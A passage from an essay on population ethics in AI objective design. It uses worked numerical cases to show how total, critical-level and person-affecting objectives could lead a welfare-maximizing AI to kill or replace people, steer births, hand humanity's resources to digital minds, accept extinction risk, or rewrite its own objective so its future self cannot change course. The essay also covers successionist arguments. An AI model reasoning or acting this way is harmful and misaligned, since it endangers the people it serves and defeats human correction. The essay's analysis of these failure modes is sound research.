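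Letting wishes expire at death would remove the dead from the vote, but it would give the AI a reason to kill people whose wishes it cannot satisfy. Suppose a frustrated wish subtracts 6 a year from Ben's +4. He contributes −20 over the decade if he lives and 0 if he dies and the wish expires with him, so the AI gains 20 by killing him. If the wish still counts for the rest of the decade after his death, he contributes −60, and killing him loses 40. Counting wishes for a fixed term after death, say 20 years, would therefore be safer, but on the same assumption about deaths, it would give the dead 1.2 billion votes.

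The designer could instead count only wishes about the holder's own affairs, such as burial, belongings and private letters. This fits the intuition that Ben has some claim over what happens to his body but none over his grandchildren's religion. The boundary is not always clear, though. Ben owned the orchard, but honouring his wish to keep it for ever would also restrict how everyone after him may use the land. A parent's wish for a child's happiness is about someone else, yet it is one of Pitcher's main examples. The most reasonable of these options seems to be combining this limit with a fixed term, which would protect Ben's will for a generation without letting him control the orchard for centuries.

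### Whose wishes enter an extrapolated volition?

Many wishes, past and present, rest on factual mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. It would start from the wishes of "those billions now in existence", who could then change the procedure. Yudkowsky gives the example of extending citizenship to chimpanzees, and they could presumably admit the dead in the same way.

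Yudkowsky also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. In discussing whether the programmers should check the outcome before letting the AI act, he imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The worry applies even more to people who died in 1800 and never had the chance to reconsider. Extrapolation is supposed to correct such attitudes, so counting the extrapolated wishes of the dead would be less alarming than counting their actual wishes. But the extrapolation Yudkowsky has in mind uses a detailed model of each person's mind, and there is hardly any evidence from which to build one for most of the dead.

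Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, concedes that some of the dead contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, and that their extrapolated wishes would be less alien than those of animals. It still proposes starting with the living, because they are a simple group to agree on and include everyone in the current political process. If the extrapolated wishes of a large majority of the living favoured including the physicist Leo Szilard, the AI could add him later. If they did not, he would not be there to object. Infants, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom medicine could revive count from the start, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

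This argument is mainly about avoiding conflict and does not show that the dead have no claim. A reader's comment on the page disputes that the living are such an obvious group, because an old-fashioned person might want equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might want votes for future generations.

Arbital also draws on Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, devised for people unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates bargain, and each can use more of its influence on the decisions it cares about most. The model doesn't determine who gets a delegate, but it would reduce the effect of including the dead, because a living minority with strong wishes could prevail where the dead cared only slightly. The terms of the bargaining would still matter, because in Bostrom's original version a delegate chosen at random becomes dictator if talks fail. The dead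 would then have a 92% chance of getting their way without an agreement.

If the AI serves the wishes of only those people who are alive when its list is drawn up, the date of the list matters. A list drawn up at launch would exclude anyone who died the day before, and a group that controls the launch could gain by waiting for its opponents to die. Fixing the list in advance, and keeping people on it if they die before the launch, would remove that incentive, but it would also mean that the AI served some dead people's wishes from its first day.

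## What happens if the objective counts everyone who could be born?

On the total view, Dee's birth adds 30 points to the score, the same as adding 30 points in total to Ana's remaining years. Suppose Ana and Ben would be the parents but don't want a child, and raising Dee would lower each one's welfare by 1 point a year for ten years. Together they would lose 20 points and Dee's life would add 30, so the AI has a reason to make the birth happen. If Dee would live for 80 years at +3, the birth would add 240 points. Ana and Ben have 120 points of welfare left between them, so the score would rise even if parenthood reduced their welfare to zero.

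The AI might never need to force anyone to have children. If it ran a health service, it could let contraceptives run short, fund fertility clinics ahead of hospices, or keep giving couples reasons to have another baby. It would count a couple staying childless as a loss equal to a death that takes away 240 points of good life.

### How far would the population grow?

Suppose machines produce 1,000 units a year, everyone gets an equal share, and a person who consumes c units has a yearly welfare of 10 − 20/c.

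| People | Units each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 9 | 450 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 800 |
| 250 | 4 | 5 | 1,250 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2 | 800 |
| 500 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The total peaks at 250 people. A 251st person would have a welfare of 4.98, but would lower everyone else's by 0.02, which adds up to 5. So an AI that maximizes total welfare does not automatically fill the world with people whose lives are barely worth living. It stops when a newcomer's welfare no longer exceeds what the newcomer costs everyone else. In this example that leaves people at 5, half the most that anyone could have. (If newcomers also produced something, the AI would go further.)

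This stopping point depends heavily on the zero level. If the designer mistakenly adds 5 to everyone's yearly welfare, the AI expands the population to 375 people, each with a true welfare of 2.5. With an error of 10, it expands to 500 people at zero, and with a larger error it creates people whose lives are bad for them. A floor of −5 for both the dead and the unborn has the same effect as the error of 5, so a designer who adds this floor to discourage killing also gets a more crowded world.

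### The Repugnant Conclusion

Ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 1 trillion. If another world contains 1.1 trillion people with a lifetime welfare of 1 each, its total is 1.1 trillion, so the total view ranks it higher. However large or happy the first population is, a large enough population at 1 will have a higher total. This is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. A life at 1 could be dull, or it could contain great joy and terrible suffering that almost cancel out.

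Some of the lives in the larger world can even be dreadful. Suppose 10 billion people have a lifetime welfare of −100 and another 2.1 trillion have a welfare of 1. The total is again 1.1 trillion, so this world also ranks above one with 10 billion people at 100. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

Parfit also reached the conclusion by steps that do not assume the total view, so giving up that view may not be enough to avoid it. The steps below are his, with numbers added.

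| World | Who lives in it | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and a separate 10 billion at 50 | 75 |
| B− | Two separate groups of 10 billion, all at 80 | 80 |
| B | The same 20 billion at 80, in one group | 80 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because the original people are just as well off and the others are glad to be alive. B− seems better than A+, because it is more equal and has higher average and total welfare. B only merges the two groups, so it is as good as B−. Together, these judgments imply that B is better than A, although many people comparing the two directly would prefer A.

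The same argument applies to B. We can add another 20 billion people with a welfare of 40, equalize everyone at 64, and repeat. Each round doubles the population and reduces each person's welfare by a fifth. After 21 rounds there are about 21 quadrillion people, each with a lifetime welfare of roughly 0.9.

One could block this by denying that A+ is at least as good as A, as the average view does. But that view implies that 10 billion extra people with good lives, who harm nobody, make the world worse. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject a different assumption, that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. On their view, B can be better than A+, and A+ no worse than A, without B being better than A.

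That may be right about value, but a designer who wants the AI to maximize a score can't use it. If each outcome gets one number, and B scores higher than A+ and A+ higher than A, then B must score higher than A. An AI that chose by pairwise comparisons instead might move from A to A+, then to B, then back to A, and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Other philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, defend the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö argues that people in B have worse lives than people in A, but there are enough of them to make up for it. He also thinks names like "repugnant" prejudice the discussion. In 2021 a group including Tännsjö, Greaves, Yew-Kwang Ng and Toby Ord agreed that a satisfactory theory of population ethics does not have to avoid the conclusion. This is a weaker claim than saying the conclusion is true, but it means that the Repugnant Conclusion alone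 is no longer enough to reject the total view.

One argument for acceptance is that nobody can picture a trillion lives, so our intuitions about them may be unreliable. I think this is a reasonable reply to the question of which world is better.

A world of 1.1 trillion people at welfare level 1 has a higher total than world A, where 10 billion people live at level 100, but that is a poor reason to let an AI act on the comparison. An AI that started from A might have to take 99 of every 100 points of welfare from the 10 billion people already alive to make room for the rest. The ranking is also sensitive to where the zero level is set. If it were 2 points too low, the 1.1 trillion people would really be at −1 and their world's total would be −1.1 trillion, while A's total would fall only from 1 trillion to 980 billion.

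### Asking more of a new life

On a critical-level theory with a level of 50, the AI subtracts 50 from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up the results. Dee's birth then contributes 30 − 50 = −20, so the AI would prevent it. Dee would need to live for more than 16 years and eight months at +3 a year to be worth creating.

This blocks the version of the Repugnant Conclusion with lives at 1, because each such life now subtracts 49. World A scores 10 billion × 50, or 500 billion, and no number of people at 1 can match that. Parfit's steps also fail to improve on B. Moving from A to A+ leaves the score unchanged, and moving to B raises it to 600 billion, but adding 20 billion people at 40 to B lowers it to 400 billion. Levelling everyone at 64 then raises it only to 560 billion.

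A similar conclusion still follows at a higher level of welfare, because more than 500 billion people at 51 would rank above A. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 51 is. In the running example, it contains less welfare than seven of Ana's years, or as much as an 80-year life averaging about 0.6 a year, which many people would still find disappointing. Raising the critical level makes the lives in the larger population better, but it also makes the AI prevent more good lives.

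The level gives the AI no reason to kill Ben, as long as it applies to his whole life and not only to the years he has left. But a level of 5 for each year would have the same effect as subtracting 5 from everyone's yearly welfare, so the AI would kill him.

In the machine economy, a critical level of 50 makes only a modest difference. If everyone lives for 50 years, that is 1 point a year, and the AI stops at 225 people with a welfare of 5.5 instead of 250 with 5. To raise welfare to 7, the designer would need a critical level of 200, which would rule out any child who would live for less than 25 years at +8.

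### The Sadistic Conclusion

A positive critical level leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that adding some miserable lives can be better than adding many mildly good ones. Suppose the AI has to choose between creating one person with a lifetime welfare of −80, like Cal's, and creating seven children like Dee. The miserable life scores −80 − 50 = −130 and the seven good lives score 7 × −20 = −140, so the AI creates the miserable person.

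The AI can choose much worse suffering when the alternative is a larger number of good lives. One life at −1,000 scores −1,050, but 53 children like Dee together score −1,060. The AI would therefore create one person with a terrible life rather than 53 people with short but good lives.

Lowering the critical level reduces the problem without removing it. The table compares one new life at −80 with new lives at +10.

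| Critical level | Effect of Dee's birth | Lives at +10 that score worse than one at −80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | No number |
| 25 | +5 | 8 or more |
| 50 | −20 | 4 or more |
| 100 | −70 | 3 or more |

Setting the critical level at zero avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but it turns the theory into the total view, which brings back the original Repugnant Conclusion. The average view does not avoid the Sadistic Conclusion either, since Grill concedes that it can favour adding one bad life over two good ones.

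An AI with a critical level would rather create none of these people, so the Sadistic Conclusion only matters when it has to create one group or the other. It could face that choice because an AI seldom controls everything. If parents insist on having children, the AI might only be able to choose which fertility programme to fund or which screening tests to offer. The critical level can also hurt people who already exist. The AI would let Ana lose up to 20 points to prevent Dee's birth, although Dee's life would have been good and would have harmed nobody.

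### Killing Ben to make room

If there is room for only one person, the AI can also replace one person with another. Ben's remaining ten years are worth 40. A new person who lived for ten years at +5 would add 50, so on the total view it is better by 10 points to kill Ben and create the newcomer, even though Ben has done nothing wrong and his life is good.

This differs from killing Cal, whose remaining years were bad for him. It also differs from killing Ben to raise an average, because the total falls by 40 if nobody takes his place. A newcomer could displace Ana in this way only with a welfare above +8 a year.

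The AI might spare Ben because killing him would harm others. If Ana would miss him enough to lose more than 1 point a year, her grief would outweigh the gain. The killing might also frighten people or damage their trust in the AI. But these harms protect him only when the gain is small. A newcomer at +9 would add 90 points, making the gain 50, and Ana would have to lose more than 5 points a year for her grief to outweigh it.

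Ana's grief could even lead the AI to replace her too. Suppose it can fill all three adults' places with newcomers at +5. Without counting her grief, keeping Ana and replacing Ben and Cal scores 80 + 50 + 50 = 180, while replacing all three scores 150. But if losing Ben and Cal would lower Ana's welfare by more than 3 points a year, replacing her as well gives the higher score.

A lifetime critical level of 50 would protect Ben from the original newcomer, whose ten years at +5 would now score zero. The protection weakens the longer a newcomer would live, so it would not protect Ben, who has only ten years left, from one who would live for more than 18 years.

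### Killing everyone to make room

The total view has the same problem on a larger scale, and appealing to indirect harms is a weaker reply here because no humans would be left to grieve. In 1984, Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument, according to which a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Knutsson observes that philosophers have barely discussed it since, although they still cite R. N. Smart's world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism.

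Knutsson rephrases a case from earlier writers and names it Suboptimal Earth. An agent can kill all humans, or every sentient creature on the planet, and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. The total welfare of the future would be greater, though perhaps only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism, which combines the total view with a duty to bring about the best outcome, implies that the killing and replacement would be right. Ana, Ben and Cal have 100 points left between them, so three replacements at +3.4 a year for ten years would be enough, because they would total 102. In a second version, everyone killed was living in a paradise without suffering.

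Knutsson argues that the world destruction argument gives no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. He also thinks replacement is more objectionable than destruction. We sometimes accept killing to prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to hurt others. Killing people so that happier ones can exist is harder to defend. I find this convincing in the case of Ben, who would lose ten good years so that someone else could have slightly better ones.

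 It also explains why many people who would consider an early death for Cal would refuse to consider one for Ben.

Negative utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since it favours killing everyone without replacing them. But it would reject replacing people with others if this increased total suffering, even if it increased happiness by much more. Traditional utilitarianism would approve of that replacement.

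Some people are willing to accept replacement, at least if it happens gently. Tännsjö has written that it is good for old people to make way for new generations, and that humanity should step aside for wiser and happier beings if it can create them. He imagines a sky in which every star is a blissful robot. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never supported killing everyone to bring this about. The difference between stepping aside and being killed matters to most people, but under the total view it matters only through its effects on welfare. If killing everyone today produced slightly more welfare than waiting for them to die naturally, killing them would be better under that view.

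Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson gives several reasons to take this seriously. Someone with an unusual moral view usually achieves more by cooperating with others than by fighting them. A plan to kill everyone with AI could fail and either prevent a huge amount of future welfare or create a huge amount of suffering, so a utilitarian should probably prefer a careful and peaceful approach. There is also an argument from decision theory. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason in similar ways, so one agent's decision to kill everyone is evidence that others will do things that agent would hate.

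But these reasons depend on the situation. Knutsson suggests that an agent might one day be so confident in an AI's values that killing everyone would be optimal. A welfare-maximizing AI could also kill people even if their deaths weren't its goal, either by using up resources they need or to keep them from interfering with its plans. The reply weakens as the agent becomes more powerful, as it does for the ruler in R. N. Smart's example.

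R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that people usually get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating each case, so a good utilitarian would acquire habits that made killing unthinkable. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if a person with good habits would not do it. The best habits may also differ for a president or a dictator, who might face a choice with enormous stakes, where calculation seems most appropriate. An AI in control of a country would be in a similar position. Hare's advice is still sensible for an AI that makes mistakes about welfare, but the case for following it would weaken as the AI's estimates improved.

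A designer could forbid the AI from killing, whatever the effect on its score. That would protect Ben from being killed and replaced, but the AI's score would still rise if he died early and someone happier was born in his place. The AI would therefore have no reason to save him from an illness if saving him prevented that birth.

Changing how the objective adds up welfare doesn't remove the problem. Knutsson expects prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the badly off, to face much the same objection. An AI that maximized average welfare could raise it by replacing everyone with slightly happier people. A theory that valued beauty as well as welfare could favour replacing everyone with happier beings in a more beautiful world.

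### Minds that need less

Replacing existing people with new humans has practical limits. A baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise, and will probably have about as much capacity for welfare as anyone else. Neither limit need apply to digital minds, which run on computers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and they give nine ways digital minds might qualify.

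The simplest is energy use. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy for Ben's ten years could support 1,200 years of digital life. If those years were also worth +4 each, they would add 4,800 points, compared with 40 from Ben's. Their total would still be higher if each digital year were worth only +0.04.

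Digital minds could also run faster than human brains, perhaps thousands of times faster, and fit many years of experience into one calendar year, though this uses more hardware. A mind that already exists could benefit from running faster, so this benefit does not depend on creating anyone new.

Digital minds might also have better experiences than humans do. Human pleasures fade with boredom and repetition because evolution shaped them to promote reproduction rather than happiness. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating matters as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance, or with pleasures beyond anything a human brain can feel.

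If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a designer could produce it with even fewer resources by creating minds whose main desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some theories exclude such odd desires, but Shulman and Bostrom think designers could give minds versions of ordinary desires, such as for friendship or achievement, that are easy to satisfy in virtual reality. Desires of superhuman strength are harder to make sense of. Adding a constant to a mind's utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes none of its choices, so we cannot tell from its choices alone that it wants something more strongly than Ben does.

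The size of digital mind that maximizes total welfare depends on how a mind's welfare grows with the resources it uses. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use, the AI gets the highest total by creating vast numbers of tiny minds, which is close to the Repugnant Conclusion. If welfare grows faster, it gets the highest total from a few giant minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare for the resources used.

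*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the earlier paper conflates two claims, that a single digital mind could get more welfare from its resources than any human, and that digital minds could outnumber us. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, where a thousand minds with a welfare of 5 count the same as one with a welfare of 5,000, but it matters on most other views. For an AI that maximized average welfare, adding the single mind to a population with an average of 5 would be an improvement, but adding the thousand minds would not.

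### Deleting the old version

Replacement might become routine for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a company could delete one and immediately start a copy of the newest edition on the same hardware. Competition could encourage this and lead to enormous numbers of short lives, even though each mind could have lasted a very long time.

On the total view, nothing is lost when a mind is deleted and replaced by an equally well-off one. Ten minds that each run for a year at +8 add 80 points, and so does one mind that runs for ten years at +8. A lifetime critical level of 50 subtracts 50 points from each life, so the ten short lives score 10 × (8 − 50) = −420 and the long one scores 80 − 50 = 30. Anyone who thinks constant deletion would be bad therefore has a reason to favour critical levels.

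But the designer would then have to decide when a new life begins. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running again. If each restart counts as a new life, the AI subtracts another 50 every time. If restarts don't count, a company could delete and restart a mind every night without affecting the score. The total view at least avoids this question, because it counts the welfare in each stretch of life regardless of who lives it.

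### How sure would the AI need to be?

All of this assumes that digital minds can have welfare, and nobody knows whether they can. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that they might have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences, and philosophers disagree about whether desires alone would give them strong claims to welfare. If they have no welfare, replacing Ben with them loses 40 points and gains nothing.

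Uncertainty does little to restrain an AI that maximizes expected welfare, though. If the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that digital minds have welfare, and that they would be at +4 if they did, then 1,200 years of digital life has an expected value of 48. Because that is more than Ben's 40, the AI would replace him even though it was 99% sure that nobody would benefit.

The welfare of digital minds might also be negative. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025) asked experts to estimate the overall welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as roughly neutral, the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but 20% expected a negative balance. These forecasts cover whatever minds people build. An AI designed to create happy ones could presumably do better,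 but it would have to know which minds were happy. Experts disagree even about the welfare of farm chickens, whose brains, behaviour and evolutionary history we partly understand.

### A sliver for humanity

Once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them everything and let humanity perish when we are no longer useful to them. Shulman and Bostrom draw this conclusion but do not recommend acting on it. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% would far exceed everything we have today.

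This compromise is very attractive to people who are unsure about ethics or have to bargain with others who disagree. But an AI that maximizes total welfare would still prefer 100% to 99.99%. It would choose the compromise only if keeping humans helped it in some other way, or if its objective gave humans separate weight.

Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the compromise would last by itself. Digital minds could soon form an overwhelming majority, and ordinary principles of fairness would then favour them. If they had an equal right to a basic income, for example, the payment might have to fall below what a human needs to survive. One solution would be to create mostly happy digital minds that wanted to preserve the arrangement, but Shulman and Bostrom see an ethical problem in designing someone's preferences to secure their consent. They want any compromise to include strong measures against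 creating minds with extremely bad lives, even if these measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

### Would replacing humanity be bad?

This philosophical problem has recently become a dispute about the AI industry too. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humans with AIs, and that the theory's influence at AI companies therefore endangers humanity. The essay describes the 0.01% reserve as a terrarium for humans. It also raises the concern that utilitarians who would never choose extinction might accept a risk of it, for instance by releasing AIs with utilitarian values after the public had voted to keep humans in charge.

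The argument about the theory is sound, and the calculation for Ben is a small example of it. The evidence about what people in AI believe is much weaker. The essay cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates from his own impressions that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept human extinction because AIs will be morally better than us, and another one in twenty because AIs will be fitter to survive. Much of the rest is about the friendships, marriages and past affiliations of people at AI companies, and AI Frontiers admits that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

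Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has openly said that human extinction would be OK if we really were preventing the universe from being as good as it could be. AI Frontiers classes Sutton with people who value intelligence and complexity more than welfare, so his reasoning would not necessarily apply to an AI that maximized welfare.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for such views. AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable is comforting. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't show that their views are wrong. Believing that humans will always matter most could be just as comforting.

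Part of the dispute is about what counts as replacement. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the usual label covers only those who would hand the world to AIs. Torres argues that many others in Silicon Valley reject that idea but still want posthumans to take over from our species. They hope to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. It matters enormously to someone who plans to upload whether the result would really be them or only a happy stranger with their memories, but the total view gives both outcomes the same score.

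Most people who think human extinction would be bad think so because it would involve billions of deaths, probably with terrible suffering, and because humanity would lose everything it could still have done or enjoyed. An AI that maximizes total welfare counts both the lives cut short and the lost future, but as losses that enough happy successors can make up for. It values human art, friendships and unfinished projects only for the welfare they produce.

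A designer could tell the AI to count only human welfare. This would remove the reason to replace Ben with a digital stranger, but the AI would still need to determine whether an upload of Ben was human. If it was, the AI could starve the original Ben and use the resources he would have consumed to run thousands of copies. If it wasn't, uploading him would count as killing him, a loss of 40 points, even if he had chosen it and his upload was delighted.

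## Can the objective count only people who exist or will exist anyway?

If an AI gave no weight to the people who might take Ben's place, replacing him would never raise its score, because it would lose his 40 points without counting the newcomer's 50. It also wouldn't press Ana and Ben to have a child they don't want. This is the appeal of person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson described himself as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

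Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* compares two uses of a $4,500 donation. The donor can fund malaria prevention and save a child who will live another 70 years, or fund efforts to prevent nuclear war and raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 100 quadrillion more lives of 70 years each, the nuclear donation adds ten lives on average, so it is better on the total view. On a person-affecting view, the donor may save the child instead. Thornley rejects person-affecting views but grants that they are a natural way to avoid the total view's conclusion.

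### Three ways to draw the line

Person-affecting views differ over whose welfare counts. Presentism counts the people alive when the AI decides. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whatever the AI does, including a child due next month. Actualism counts everyone who exists in the outcome the AI actually brings about, including people it chose to create.

Dee's case has two versions. In the first, Dee would live for ten years at +3, but raising a child would lower Ana and Ben's combined welfare by 20 points. In the second, Dee would live for ten years at −8, in constant pain, but the birth would raise the three adults' welfare by 5 points, perhaps because Dee's bone marrow could treat Cal.

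| Who counts | Birth of Dee at +3 | Birth of Dee at −8 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | −20, so the AI prevents it | +5, so the AI brings it about |
| People who will exist whatever the AI does | −20, so the AI prevents it | +5, so the AI brings it about |
| People in the outcome the AI chooses | +10 if Dee is born, −20 if not | −75 if Dee is born, +5 if not |

Presentism and necessitarianism give the same result because Dee is neither alive nor certain to exist. Neither view counts the 80 points of suffering, so an AI following either one would create a miserable child for any benefit to the adults, however small. Thornley describes the reverse case, in which someone makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives. A view that gives no weight to new people implies that this is wrong, which is very hard to believe.

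Under actualism, whether Dee counts depends on what the AI does. If it creates the happy Dee, Dee counts and the birth comes out 10 points ahead. If it doesn't, only the parents' 20 points count and childlessness comes out ahead. Either choice therefore looks right once the AI has made it. With the miserable Dee, either choice looks wrong, because creating Dee does 75 points of damage and refraining gives up 5 points for the sake of someone who doesn't count. So actualism can't guide an AI that has yet to decide. A programmer might avoid this problem by scoring each outcome by the welfare of whoever exists in it, but that is the total view, which puts Ben in danger again.

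Necessitarianism counts children who will be born whatever the AI does, while presentism leaves them out. Suppose the AI has one dose of an antibiotic, which would give 1 point of welfare to Ana, who has a mild infection now, or 30 points to a baby due next month. A presentist AI would give it to Ana. It would also use up aquifers and fisheries within the lifetimes of people now alive, saving some only if those people might need it later or would be unhappy about what happened to their children.

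It would also gamble with everyone who might come later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk existing people should accept from an AI far more capable than humans. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would keep their death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises their life expectancy when

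(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom's fuller models often favour waiting a few months or years while safety improves, but the billions who would never be born after a failure do not appear in them. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that this is not the stance he would endorse all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view.

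### The non-identity problem

Necessitarianism would protect few future people. There will almost certainly be people in the next century, but hardly any particular person will exist whatever the AI does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split-second delay in conception would probably mean a different sperm and therefore a different child. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. An AI that sets train timetables or hospital shifts changes who meets whom and when couples conceive. After a few generations, it would probably have affected everyone's conception, so necessitarianism would no longer protect anyone.

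Parfit's best-known example is a community that can either deplete its natural resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that, though still worth living. The choice affects who has children with whom, and when, so different people live in the distant future under each policy. Those who live after depletion would never have existed under conservation, so depletion is not worse for them. It seems to be worse for nobody, yet most people think it is wrong.

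Suppose depletion gives each of the 8 billion people alive today 1 extra point of welfare. It also leads to 10 billion people in the distant future with a lifetime welfare of 20 each, where conservation would have led to 10 billion different people at 100 each. The total view counts a loss of 800 billion points against a gain of 8 billion. A presentist or necessitarian AI counts only the gain, so it depletes. An actualist AI can defend either policy afterwards, because the future people who exist under each policy would not have existed under the other.

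*Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius 2009) gives a starker case. In one possible future everyone has a hellish life, and in the other everyone has an excellent one. The two futures contain different people, and people alive today are equally well off either way. A view that ignores anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes cannot rank the excellent future higher. An AI that followed this view would choose the hellish future if it made just one person alive today slightly better off.

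The problem also arises in ordinary medicine. Arrhenius discusses two programmes that Parfit imagined. One would treat women during pregnancy for a condition that disables the child. The other would test women before pregnancy for a condition that has the same effect but passes within two months, and advise them to wait. Each would lead to 1,000 fewer disabled children. But a woman who waits will have a different child, so only the treatment during pregnancy benefits anyone in particular. An AI that ignored people who exist in only one outcome would fund the treatment programme even if the testing programme could prevent a million disabilities.

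Some philosophers accept these results. David Boonin suggests that depletion looks wrong only because low welfare usually means that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that depletion is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, I think fairly, that philosophers have had the difference clearly in mind since Parfit and still think depletion is wrong. An AI designer has even less reason to follow Boonin, because nearly everything a powerful AI does over a long period would fall into this supposedly unusual category.

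### Pairing people up

Another response is to compare the welfare of different people across outcomes. In one of Thornley's examples, the choice is between creating Healthy, who would have a welfare of 100, and Unhealthy, a different person who would have a welfare of 1. "Narrow" person-affecting views permit either, since each is a new person. "Wide" views require creating Healthy, because they treat the two as counterparts, almost as if they were one person whose welfare could be either 100 or 1. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops an account of this kind, meant to solve the non-identity problem without leading to the Repugnant Conclusion.

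In the depletion example, pairing gives each of the 10 billion people at 20 a counterpart at 100, so the AI counts the loss of 800 billion points and conserves. But under a simple version of pairing, the AI can still gain the 8 billion points if it depletes the resources and also prevents all the distant births. No one is then left to pair with the people at 100, so the AI can ignore them as extra people.

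*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues against both kinds of view.

The 2024 paper tests narrow views on a choice between creating Amy at welfare level 1, creating Bobby at 100, and creating both at 10. Creating Amy at 1 looks wrong because she could have had 10 alongside a happy Bobby, and creating both looks wrong because Bobby could have had 100, which leaves creating only Bobby. But if the AI can't create both, a narrow view permits creating Amy at 1. So whether the AI may create Amy at 1 depends on whether it could create both, an option it would reject anyway.

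Narrow views can also lead an AI to rank its options in a cycle. In a case adapted from Arrhenius, a clinic can help any two of three possible children come into existence.

| Children born | First child | Second child | Third child |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 10 | 5 | – |
| Second and third | – | 10 | 5 |
| Third and first | 5 | – | 10 |

If the AI ignores people who exist in only one of the two outcomes it compares, each row is better than the one above it, and the top row is better than the bottom one. Arrhenius prefers a compromise that counts everyone's welfare but subtracts something when people are worse off than they could have been. Each row then scores 15 − 5 = 10, so the ranking is no longer circular. The compromise also ranks treatment during pregnancy above advice to wait when both help the same number of children. But because it counts everyone, Dee's good life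 and a happy replacement for Ben both add points again.

### When new people arrive

Presentism has a further problem if the AI makes plans. Dee counts for nothing before birth and fully afterwards, so the AI's aims change when Dee is born, and the AI can predict this change.

Suppose Ana and Ben want a child and will have Dee next year unless the AI interferes. The AI has one course of medicine, which next year would give either 25 points of welfare to Ana or 40 to Dee. Today Dee's 40 points don't count, so the objective favors giving the medicine to Ana. After Dee is born they will count, so the AI will give the medicine to her. By today's standard that would lose 25 points, so the AI has a reason to stop its future self from doing it.

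| What the AI does today | Gain for people alive today |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so Dee gets the medicine next year | 0 |
| Prevents the birth, which costs Ana and Ben 20 points, and treats Ana next year | +5 |
| Treats Ana now, when the medicine is worth only 15 to her | +15 |
| Rewrites its objective so that Dee will never count, and treats Ana next year | +25 |

The AI does best by rewriting its objective. If it can't do that, it uses the medicine early, even though the medicine could do more good next year for either Ana or Dee. If it can do neither, it prevents the birth of a child both parents want.

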